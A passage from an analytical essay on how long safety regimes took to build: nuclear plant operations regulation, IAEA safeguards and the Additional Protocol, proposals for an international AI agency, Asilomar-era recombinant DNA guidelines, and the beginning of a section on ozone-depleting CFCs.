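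It's hard to know how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time. The measure also has a weakness. In September 1989 INPO's own president warned the NRC that too much emphasis on counting shutdowns could cause unsafe practices. For instance, an operator under pressure to avoid a shutdown may keep a reactor running when it ought to stop.

INPO clearly helped, but the utilities still needed a regulator. In 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost all the water feeding its steam system, partly because its staff had not tested or maintained the backup pumps. That year the NRC traced more than 35 percent of the serious incidents of the previous decade to poor maintenance. It adopted a maintenance rule in 1991, over the industry's objection that the rule was unnecessary.

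### Did regulation stall nuclear power?

Many people in the industry thought that safety rules had priced it out of the market. Walker and Wellock compare two plants in New England:

| | Yankee Rowe | Seabrook |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a construction permit | 1956 | 1973 |
| Received an operating licence | 1960 | 1990 |
| Capacity | 175 megawatts | 1,150 megawatts |
| Construction cost | About $39 million | Over $6 billion |
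| Cost per kilowatt | About $220 | About $5,200 |

Consumer prices rose just over fourfold between 1960 and 1990, so the real cost per kilowatt was roughly five times higher at Seabrook. In 1994 the consultants Towers Perrin, working for an industry group, called the NRC's practices a serious threat to nuclear power. The NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin, conceded that the agency might sometimes have imposed costs that the safety benefits didn't justify. Excessive rules can also cause deaths if they push utilities towards dirtier fuels. David Okrent, a former member of the safeguards committee, said that people who don't pursue safety cost-effectively are "killing people", according to *Book Review*, a LessWrong essay on Wellock's history *Safe Enough?*.

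However, utilities ordered their last reactors in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, so the rules that followed the accident can't have caused the collapse in orders. They may have prevented a recovery, and they certainly affected plants still under construction. The early prices were also misleading, because General Electric and Westinghouse sold plants at a fixed price in the 1960s to win customers and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Utilities then moved to larger plants much faster than their experience justified, and their giant coal plants were disappointing too. Seabrook was an unusually bad case, with long legal proceedings and a governor of Massachusetts who refused to help plan an evacuation. The NRC gave full-power licences to more than 40 other reactors in the nine years after August 1980.

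Regulation probably raised costs a good deal, but comparing two such different plants can't show by how much. Some of the expense may have come from regulating late. The AEC let companies start building before it had settled every safety question, and meeting a new requirement costs much more when a plant is half built than when it is still being designed.

### The advantage of a government monopoly

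Until 1954, no American company could build a power reactor for itself, whereas steamboat builders had needed nobody's permission. The government also continued to own the fuel for some years after that. The AEC could practise on its own reactors, most of them at isolated sites, and write rules before companies had invested much. When North Carolina State wanted a reactor, the AEC could withhold the uranium. If a private technology needs no such scarce ingredient, the government has to pass a law before it can stop anyone from building it.

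The monopoly gave the AEC a head start, but it also left the country's nuclear expertise in an agency that wanted reactors built, and this weakened regulation for twenty years. The head start helped only with hazards that engineers could work out on paper. Nobody had run a large commercial plant before 1957, so ten years of preparation taught the AEC little about how tired or badly trained operators would behave in one.

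### The four dates

This case needs two sets of dates, because the rules for designing and siting reactors were ready long before effective oversight of how people ran them.

| Date | Design and siting | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 1957: Shippingport starts up | 1957: Shippingport starts up |
| Recognition | 1947: the AEC asks experts to study reactor accidents | 1975: the Browns Ferry fire |
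| Start | 1947: the same committee begins its reviews | 1979: the NRC and the utilities respond to Three Mile Island |
| Effectiveness | 1957: radiation limits, licensing and mandatory expert review are in place | About 1985: inspectors work at every site and shutdowns are falling |

The regime for reactor design and siting was on time, with a lag and a build time of 10 years each. The regime for reactor operation came 28 years after the hazard, although its lag was 10 years and its build time was 6.

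The 1947 recognition date is on the early side, since the committee advised the government and not the public. A General Electric manager told Congress in 1954 that accidents were possible, and counting from that warning would cut the first lag to 3 years. The 1985 date is an estimate and could be off by a few years either way. Starting the second build in 1974, when the AEC first stationed inspectors at plants, would lengthen it from 6 years to 11.

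## International nuclear safeguards, 1945 to 1997

The US government could keep an American college from running a reactor by withholding uranium, but it couldn't stop other countries that way for long. A country with its own uranium and engineers can build nuclear plants for electricity and then use them to make material for bombs. International safeguards are checks meant to detect this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna organisation that reports to the United Nations, carries out most of them.

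A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants make highly enriched uranium by raising the share of uranium-235, the form that splits most easily. Plutonium builds up in reactor fuel, and reprocessing plants dissolve the used fuel to extract it.

### How safeguards work

A country declares its nuclear material to the IAEA, and each plant keeps accounts of what comes in and goes out. Inspectors check the accounts, count fuel assemblies and take samples. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements. AMC Insights (2026) reports that the IAEA now carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

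Safeguards are meant to make it likely that other governments find out in time to respond if a government takes its own plutonium for weapons. They do not physically stop it from doing so. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* notes that these amounts allow for material wasted while making a bomb.

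The standard goal is to detect such a loss within one month if the material is ready to use, and within three months if it is still inside used fuel. The IAEA bases these times on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon, assuming the state has already built and tested the weapon's other parts.

Inspectors can count fuel assemblies, but plutonium in a reprocessing plant is a liquid or a powder, and they have to measure it. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, revisits a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a plant that handles 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. Once a year, the operator measures everything in the plant and works out the material unaccounted for:

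opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no theft, the result is zero. Here is roughly what happens when the measurements are off by 1 percent:

| Step | Calculation | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium passing through in a year | | 7,500 kg |
| Typical error (standard deviation) | 1% × 7,500 | 75 kg |
| Shortfall that sets off an alarm, if 5% of honest years may cause a false one | 1.645 × 75 | 123 kg |
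| Loss that would set off the alarm 95% of the time | 3.29 × 75 | 247 kg |
| Loss the IAEA wants to detect | | 8 kg |

The plant could lose enough plutonium for 30 bombs before inspectors could be confident that anything was missing. If someone took 8 kilograms, the alarm would go off about 6 percent of the time, hardly more often than if nobody took anything. Measuring the stock every month would reduce the smallest loss inspectors could detect to about 21 kilograms. That is still too much, and someone could avoid detection by taking a little each month.

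Cameras and seals fill part of this gap, but they don't resolve disputes over the material accounts. At a fuel factory in Tokaimura, Japan, 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for by 1994. The likely explanation was powder stuck inside the equipment, but the IAEA couldn't rule out theft by measuring from outside. The operator spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, which cut the unexplained amount to less than 10 kilograms by late 1996.

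### The Baruch Plan

In April 1945, before the atomic bomb had been used, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told President Truman that controlling it would require inspection rights of a kind nobody had contemplated. Fischer (2007), a former IAEA official who helped draft the agency's statute, dates the first public proposal for safeguards to that November, when the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada offered to share nuclear science once there were enforceable safeguards against its use in weapons.

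In March 1946 a US committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspection would not be enough if national governments ran their own nuclear programmes. It proposed that an international authority own or operate every dangerous plant. Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. He added that the authority should be able to punish violators and that no country should have a veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working.

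The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and controls afterwards. A year later it proposed reports and inspections much like those that many countries accepted around 1970, except that its version also covered the superpowers. The Americans and their allies thought the proposal was too weak. The negotiations ended in 1949 after 200 sessions, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb that August. Many American officials had expected a Soviet bomb to take up to 20 years.

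Better diplomacy might not have helped. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* notes that Stalin had ordered his own bomb project in August 1945 and had no intention of abandoning it.

### The first inspections

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed something less ambitious, an agency that would spread the benefits of civilian nuclear technology. Its statute, which 81 countries approved in 1956, also gave it the job of checking that nobody used its help for weapons. The IAEA opened in 1957.

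The IAEA had a right to inspect but no rules for doing so, and several of its members wanted none. The Soviet Union called safeguards a "spider's web" to trap developing countries. India distrusted foreign control of its new nuclear industry and proposed in 1958 that the agency delay creating a safeguards division. The agency's governing board rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 6.

The United States wanted to strengthen western Europe, but it made things worse by letting Euratom, the nuclear body of six western European countries, inspect its own members. The Soviets cared most about watching West Germany, and if IAEA inspectors couldn't go there, the Soviets had little reason to support them.

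The International Atomic Energy Agency began its safeguards work when Canada and Japan asked it to safeguard one small Japanese research reactor. The agency's board argued for several days in January 1959 before it agreed on terms, and the experience persuaded members that they needed standard rules. The first set, approved in January 1961, covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat. Inspectors had to give a week's notice and follow routes that the host government chose. They made their first inspection in 1962, at a tiny research reactor in Norway.

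In June 1963, the Soviet delegate surprised the board by saying that his country had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task. Fischer attributes this change of position mainly to worry about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. Soviet relations with Washington had also improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviets had reason to regret helping China towards a bomb. The board extended the rules to reactors of any size in 1964, to reprocessing plants in 1966 and to fuel factories in 1968.

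### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The early rules applied to particular reactors and shipments, so a country could accept inspectors at one plant and make bomb material at another. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force from March 1970, dealt with this by requiring members without nuclear weapons to renounce them and accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The treaty let the five countries that had already tested bombs keep them.

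A committee open to all IAEA members wrote the model agreement in eight months, finishing in March 1971. West Germany and Japan had large nuclear industries and worried about industrial espionage, especially because the treaty imposed no inspections on their American and British competitors. The committee therefore limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in plants that each government had declared. Even so, Japan and the Euratom countries without nuclear weapons held out for special terms, and their agreements took effect only in 1977.

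### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969, and the IAEA inspected its reactors at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Inspectors had no routine right to enter the more than 80 other structures at the site, some of which housed parts of a nuclear weapons programme.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to reveal and give up its weapons programmes, and inspectors gained the right to go anywhere without notice. In June they saw Iraqis driving away lorries loaded with enrichment equipment. By the end of October they had found three secret enrichment programmes and evidence of work on a bomb. Estimates of how close Iraq had come to a bomb varied. The head of the UN's special commission thought Iraq could have had enough material for one within 12 to 18 months. Milhollin (1993), in *Hearing on the Weaknesses in the International Atomic Energy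 Agency*, quotes two former inspectors who estimated 18 to 30 months. Weapon designers who studied the captured documents thought a working bomb was at least three years away.

The IAEA had no warning from its accounts, because Iraq ran the secret plants without using any declared material. "Special inspections" at undeclared places might have helped. The agency's agreements since 1971 had allowed them, but it had never made one and wouldn't have known where to look. Governments with spy satellites didn't share what they saw.

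Safeguards on Iraq's declared material also had a weakness. The IAEA scheduled inspections according to the amount of material in each reactor. Iraq had enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, but it was split between two reactors, so inspectors came only twice a year. After invading Kuwait, Iraq planned a crash programme to turn this inspected fuel into a single bomb.

The IAEA soon did better in North Korea, where it caught a false declaration within a year. In 1992 North Korea declared less than 100 grams of plutonium and claimed to have extracted it all in one operation. Laboratory analysis showed that there had been several operations, and American satellite pictures showed two buildings that looked like hidden waste stores. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in February 1993, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. Other governments then had to decide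 how to respond. In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its programme, but the deal put off inspection of the two buildings for at least five years.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's staff began redesigning safeguards in 1993 and called the project "Programme 93 + 2" because they expected to present their proposals in 1995. In 1995, the board approved the measures that needed no new legal powers. A committee then worked on the rest over 55 meetings, and in May 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing safeguards agreements.

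A country that accepts the protocol must tell the IAEA much more about its nuclear work. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, as well as factories that make parts for enrichment plants, even if those factories contain no nuclear material. The agency also came to rely on environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect samples of dust, water or soil and a laboratory tests them for tiny traces of uranium and plutonium. The traces can reveal work a government has not declared.

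The protocol applies only to countries that choose to join it, and the IAEA later counted 136 of them. According to Lyman, the agency's head of safeguards conceded that the new powers can't guarantee that inspectors will find every secret site.

### New weapon states and new inspection powers

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so its date is an estimate, as is South Africa's.

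| Year | Country acquires or tests a nuclear explosive | Inspectors gain a power |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Soviet Union | |
| 1952 | Britain | |
| 1960 | France | |
| 1962 | | First inspection, under rules for small reactors |
| 1964 | China | Reactors of any size |
| 1966–68 | Israel (about 1967) | Reprocessing plants and fuel factories |
| 1971 | | All declared material in NPT countries |
| 1974 | India | |
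| 1977 | | The same in Japan and Euratom's non-nuclear members |
| About 1980 | South Africa, which later dismantled its bombs | |
| 1992 | | The board reaffirms special inspections at undeclared places |
| 1997 | | Additional Protocol |
| 1998 | Pakistan | |

Three more countries had the bomb before the IAEA inspected anything. Far fewer countries acquired it after 1970 than could have. Fischer estimated in 1997 that 40 to 50 countries had the technical ability to make a simple device. Safeguards probably helped, but he thinks most of these countries chose not to build one for political reasons, such as having a nuclear-armed ally. Better inspection of NPT members would not have stopped India, Israel or Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, or South Africa, which joined only in 1991, after building its bombs.

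### Political and technical delay

Comprehensive inspections reached western Europe and Japan in 1977, 32 years after the first public proposal. Political disagreement accounts for roughly 20 of those years, with deadlock until 1953, resistance on the IAEA's board from 1957 to 1963, and bargaining from 1971 to 1977. The other 12 went mostly to drafting the statute, extending the rules and working out how to inspect. Work moved quickly after 1963, which suggests that opposition had been the main obstacle.

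Political delays also hid some technical ones. Experts did not work out how to divide a country's nuclear industry into separate accounting areas until between 1967 and 1969. The agency tested its methods at an American reprocessing plant in 1967, ran its first training course for inspectors in 1969 and began regularly analysing plutonium in its own laboratory in 1979. Even if the superpowers had agreed on inspections in 1947, they would have had to wait for much of this work. Political agreement would not have solved the measurement problem at large reprocessing plants either.

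The right to inspect undeclared sites had existed on paper since 1971, and some governments already had satellites, so much of the delay was political. The delay in environmental sampling was less political, because the IAEA first tried the method in Iraq after the Gulf War.

### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

In 2023, Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, suggested an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Afina and Lewis (2023) objected in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the two fields are very different. Altman repeated the call at a summit in New Delhi in 2026 (Kalak, 2026, *Sam Altman calls for "IAEA for AI" at global summit*).

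Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how an international AI agency might work. It would write safety standards for the most powerful AI models, check that companies follow them and help other countries benefit from the technology. Governments would start by testing models together and add inspections of data centres later. Belfield finds the IAEA's history encouraging, because its first rules covered only small reactors and it now has 178 member states, but accepts that the process may take decades.

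The history seems less encouraging to me. The IAEA took sixteen years to get from its first rules to full inspections in western Europe and Japan, and in that time China, India and probably Israel got the bomb. An AI agency that issued its first rules in 2026 and developed at the same pace would reach full inspections in 2042.

A common objection is that AI is software, which is harder to track than uranium. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) quotes Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at a Russian diplomatic academy, who thinks an AI agency is unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control. Belfield replies that training a leading model takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, and that for many steps in making those chips, only one to three companies in the world can do the work. By comparison, each item covered by nuclear export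 controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

Chips are in one way easier to account for than plutonium, because inspectors can count them and there is no 1 percent measurement error that could hide a theft. But a count doesn't show what the chips are computing, and anyone who obtains a trained model's file can copy it. There is also no stable equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium. If developers halved the computing power needed for a dangerous model every year, after ten years they would need about a thousandth of the original amount, and a limit that once covered a few giant data centres would have to cover a great many small ones. Belfield admits that the case for the agency weakens a lot if this happens. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes tracking chips and limiting the scale of training. It similarly acknowledges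 that its plan would be technically sufficient today but would become less effective as AI progresses.

Secret data centres would pose the same problem as Iraq's secret plants, so an AI agency would need intelligence and a right to visit undeclared sites from the beginning. It might still borrow particular methods from the IAEA. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 IAEA tools one at a time, which is more useful than accepting or rejecting the nuclear analogy as a whole.

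Good inspectors also need governments that will act on what they find. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage supports the idea of an AI agency but notes that hardly anyone in 2025 doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, and the country was still bombed.

### The four dates

| Date | Declared material | Undeclared material |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 1949: a second country tests a bomb | 1949: a second country tests a bomb |
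| Recognition | 1945: three governments publicly call for safeguards | 1946: the Acheson–Lilienthal committee warns that inspecting national programmes won't be enough |
| Start | 1953: Eisenhower proposes the agency | 1991: the IAEA responds to the discoveries in Iraq |
| Effectiveness | 1977: comprehensive agreements take effect in western Europe and Japan | 1997: the board approves the Additional Protocol |

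If the regime for declared material is dated to 1977, the lag is 32 years, the build time is 24 years, and the regime came 28 years after the hazard. Using 1971, when the board approved the comprehensive system, would shorten the build time to 18 years, but most of the large nuclear industries the system was meant for were still outside it. Even 1977 is generous to the regime, given the measurement errors at large plants and Iraq's plan to seize its inspected fuel.

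For undeclared material, the lag was 51 years, the build time was only 6 years, and the regime was 48 years late. The build was short because the IAEA already had inspectors, laboratories and agreements with most of the world. Counting from 1953, when work on the agency began, the build took 44 years. The powers became available in 1997, but each country still had to accept them.

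## Recombinant DNA research, 1971 to the early 1980s

Biologists in the 1970s wrote safety rules for recombinant DNA experiments in about two years, and Congress never passed a law regulating the research. Nuclear safeguards, by comparison, took governments decades to negotiate.

Recombinant DNA is DNA from different organisms that scientists have cut and joined in a test tube. They cut it with restriction enzymes, some of which leave "sticky" ends that attach to any DNA cut by the same enzyme. They usually join the foreign DNA to a vector, such as a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA found in bacteria), which carries it into a living cell. The cell then copies the foreign DNA along with its own.

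The usual host was K-12, a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. Other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Some biologists feared that an engineered bacterium might escape from a laboratory, perhaps inside a worker, and spread genes for cancer, toxins or antibiotic resistance.

### Berg's postponed experiment

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. His group also planned to put the result into *E. coli*. In June a graduate student, Janet Mertz, described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (quoted in Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant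 DNA*, 1991). Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* step that autumn.

He also organised a conference on tumour viruses in January 1973. The participants found no evidence that any known virus caused human cancer. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and their cancer rates didn't seem to have changed.

By then the technique was getting much easier. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, working in California, used a new enzyme to join plasmids carrying resistance to two different antibiotics, then put the combined plasmids into *E. coli*. Boyer described the work at a conference in June 1973, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The conference chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, made the request in a letter that *Science* published in September.

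### The pause and the Asilomar conference

The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write guidelines and called for an international meeting.

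Nobody could enforce the pause. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed it.

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, now wanted to end it without adopting the restrictions one working group had drafted. A British bacteriologist asked which members of that group had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they probably had too little experience. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory.

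On the third evening a law professor explained how courts might hold scientists liable for injuries. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that this frightened the audience and encouraged it to agree on something the next day. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and only four or five people voted against it.

In the published version, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the organisers wrote that containment should match the estimated risk, and should be strict at first and change as people learn more. A new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules on 28 February, the day after the conference ended. The committee then worked on detailed guidelines, which NIH (1976) put into force for its own laboratories, grantees and contractors on 23 June 1976. The guidelines were stricter than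 the Asilomar recommendations.

### How the guidelines classified experiments

*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains that each experiment needed both physical containment, which keeps organisms inside the laboratory, and biological containment, which makes them unlikely to survive outside it.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard practice for handling microbes |
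| P2 | Special procedures and equipment to limit escape |
| P3 | Stricter procedures and facilities, with air pressure lower than in the surrounding building |
| P4 | An isolated laboratory built for maximum containment |
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12 bacteria with vectors that rarely spread |
| EK2 | A weakened host or vector; in laboratory tests, no more than 1 in 100 million may keep the foreign DNA alive outside special conditions |
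| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals |

Suppose a researcher wanted to copy a gene from a chicken. The required containment depended on how much she knew about the DNA:

| DNA in the experiment | Containment |
|---|---|
| A mixture of fragments of all the chicken's DNA | P3 and EK2 |
| One fragment, at least 99% pure and free of harmful genes | P2 and EK2, or P3 and EK1 |
| A copied fragment from the mixture, after thorough study shows it to be harmless | P2 and EK1 |

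NIH required strict containment for mixtures of DNA because they might include an unknown harmful gene. It required even stricter containment for DNA from monkeys and other primates, which might contain viruses that infect people. This work needed either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 system or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 system. But by January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so only the few P4 laboratories could do it.

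NIH banned some experiments, including those using DNA from the most dangerous germs and those using genes for powerful toxins such as botulinum. It also banned releasing engineered organisms into the environment.

For permitted work, the researcher estimated the hazard and a committee at her university checked the facilities. NIH reviewers then looked at both when they assessed her grant application.

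### Why it took only two years

NIH could attach conditions to its grants, so it didn't need a statute. Parson had this kind of power in mind when he called scientific research fairly easy to control. The NIH committee still took 16 months to get from its first meeting to the final guidelines, about as long as OSHA's quickest standard took.

Much of the technical work was already done. Microbiologists had built high-containment laboratories for dangerous germs, the government had ranked those germs by hazard, and the National Cancer Institute had rules for tumour viruses. But biologists still had to develop the weakened bacteria, which is why EK3 lagged behind.

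The field was small, and its leading researchers had raised the alarm themselves. Unlike the invented solvent, recombinant DNA did not set off a long fight with manufacturers over whether the hazard existed. Many scientists also wanted to act before the government did.

Scientists probably obeyed the pause partly to protect their reputations. They need to publish their results, and anyone who published a forbidden experiment would have had to admit to it in front of the whole field. The power to withhold grants can't explain their compliance, since NIH had no rules at the time.

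### Relaxing the rules

The guidelines didn't end the public argument. Critics in Congress and local government wanted legal controls, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned the research. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts twelve bills in Congress between 1976 and 1979, none of which became law. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, estimated that the controversy took up a third to a half of his working hours from 1976 to 1978.

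Meanwhile, biologists were becoming less worried. At a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, they concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut germ. Virologists who met at Ascot, England, in January 1978 concluded that copying viral DNA in bacteria was no riskier than working with the virus itself, and usually less risky. Laboratories had also been doing recombinant experiments with *E. coli* for several years without any known harm.

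NIH released looser guidelines in December 1978, which took effect the next month. The new guidelines lowered the containment levels for many experiments with *E. coli* and viruses, and made universities responsible for more of the enforcement. In the early 1980s, NIH also exempted some types of experiment from review and removed duplicate reviews, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*.

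The evidence for relaxing the rules on viruses was thinner than this sequence suggests. The Ascot conclusions came from three days of expert discussion. In a direct test by the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), researchers joined DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, to bacterial DNA and measured how well the combined DNA infected mouse cells. None of the combinations was more infectious than polyoma DNA alone, and most were much less so. EMBO's committee discussed these results in February 1980, more than a year after NIH had relaxed its rules.

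Competition also played a part in NIH's decision to relax its rules. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the French authorities approved an experiment with viral DNA in a P3 laboratory when American scientists still needed P4. EMBO's representative then urged NIH to loosen its rules at a public hearing in December 1977, and the *New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing studies that Americans could not. Relaxing the rules seems to have been right, but NIH had reasons to want it besides the evidence.

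### Criticisms of Asilomar and NIH

The most common complaint was that scientists were regulating themselves. Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists, sent the Asilomar participants an open letter calling for public involvement. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH would be regulating the research it paid for. The AEC had a similar conflict between promoting reactors and making them safe.

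Self-interest affected scientists' judgement. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. Even Pollack said that he would probably have rationalised away his worries if his own work had been at stake. The usual defence of leaving scientists to judge the risks is that few outsiders understood the experiments. Fredrickson opened the committee's meetings to the public, and in 1978 his superior in government had him add members who weren't scientists. Fredrickson feared that they would not follow the technical arguments, but he later supported the change.

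Private companies were another gap in enforcement, because agencies could enforce the guidelines only on researchers who received federal funds (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Grace found that companies apparently always followed the guidelines anyway, and more rigorously than most universities, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. But only a few companies used the technique in the 1970s, so their compliance is weak evidence about what a large industry would do.

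The Asilomar organisers also left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, argued that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. That is a fair defence of a four-day meeting, but laboratory rules for careful researchers do little to stop someone who wants to make a weapon. The historian Sheldon Krimsky complained that the participants mostly considered experiments they wanted to do themselves. Blue and Hogan (2024) think that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, repeated some of these faults when it held an invitation-only conference on AI principles and later called for a pause in AI research.

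### Judging a regime when nothing happened

The National Library of Medicine reports that three decades of recombinant DNA research produced no new epidemic germ by accident. That record alone doesn't show whether the rules prevented one or the experiments were harmless from the start.

If strict containment had been preventing serious harm, some outbreaks should have occurred after 1979, as NIH relaxed it and many more laboratories took up the technique. There were none, so the ordinary experiments were probably close to harmless. This is much weaker evidence about the safety of the experiments that NIH banned or kept under strict containment.

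Grace asks instead whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. If a harmful organism would otherwise escape once a month, precautions that halved the rate would reduce the number of escapes over ten years from 120 to 60. That would prevent half the harm if each escape gave a few people a stomach ache, but if a single escape could destroy civilisation, it would delay the disaster by about a month. The actual precautions would probably have helped somewhat, but the weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers had believed.

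It is also unclear whether the scientists would have stopped if the danger had looked worse. They did ban a few experiments, but shutting down much of the field would have been far harder, especially since some of them believed that nobody should ever restrict science.

The precautions may still have been justified. Experts still disagreed in 2015 about whether biologists should have known better in 1975, when they did not know how often genes move between species in nature. Even a small chance of a terrible epidemic can justify a temporary pause. The rules delayed some useful research, and a European high-containment laboratory built in Heidelberg was soon obsolete. But the rules also improved everyday safety in a field where people had been sucking up virus cultures by mouth through cotton-plugged glass tubes.

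### The four dates

| Date | Year | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 1973 | Boyer and Cohen's method lets researchers put DNA from almost any source into bacteria |
| Recognition | 1973 | Singer and Söll publish their warning |
| Start | 1974 | Berg's committee calls for a pause and asks NIH for guidelines |
| Effectiveness | 1976 | NIH can refuse money to researchers who break the guidelines |

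The lag between the technology and the regime was 3 years, and the build time was 2 years. The pause and then the interim rules of February 1975 covered most of the lag, so researchers could do the most worrying experiments without any restriction for only about a year, from the summer of 1973 to July 1974.

Pollack's warning in 1971 doesn't count as the recognition date because it was private. The effectiveness date depends on whether NIH could detect and stop violations, because the hazard may hardly have existed and nobody can show that the guidelines reduced it. NIH had limited ability to detect violations because it relied mainly on researchers and universities to report honestly. Counting the interim rules of February 1975 as effective would cut the build time to one year. Either build time would have been longer if biologists had needed to invent the high-containment laboratory first.

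## Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, 1974 to 2010

In June 1974, a month before Berg's committee called for its pause, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Biologists could postpone their experiments, but chemical companies were already making about 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs a year. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans and to make plastic foam, because they don't burn, poison people or react with most other substances.

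The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland realised that this stability was a problem. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. More ultraviolet light at ground level causes more skin cancer and cataracts.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

In the stratosphere, ultraviolet light knocks chlorine atoms (Cl) off the CFC molecules. Each chlorine atom can then take part in two reactions:

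Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule (O₃), and the second releases the chlorine atom to destroy another. One atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it. Bromine, which comes partly from firefighting chemicals called halons, does similar damage.

Ozone loss is worst over Antarctica in spring. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, explains that a ring of wind traps very cold air there, which lets clouds form in the stratosphere. Chlorine and bromine react on the cloud particles and then destroy ozone much faster.

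CFCs also stay in the air for decades. A molecule of CFC-11, used mainly in foam, lasts about 50 years on average, and a molecule of CFC-12, used mainly in refrigerators, lasts about 100. Fifty years after a release, more than a third of the CFC-11 and about 60 percent of the CFC-12 remain.

Because CFCs break down slowly, a small cut in emissions slows their buildup but doesn't stop it. Suppose the atmosphere holds 10 million tonnes of a CFC and loses 1 percent of it, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. If people release 400,000 tonnes a year, the total grows by 300,000 tonnes a year. If they halve their emissions, it still grows by 100,000. They have to cut emissions by 75 percent to stop the total from rising.

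### From the first warning to the ozone hole

The warning spread quickly. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) issued its first global statement on ozone depletion in 1975, according to WMO (2025). US agencies proposed a ban on CFCs in most spray cans in 1977, the date the European Environment Agency gives, and issued the final rules in 1978. Most of Europe took several more years to do anything similar.

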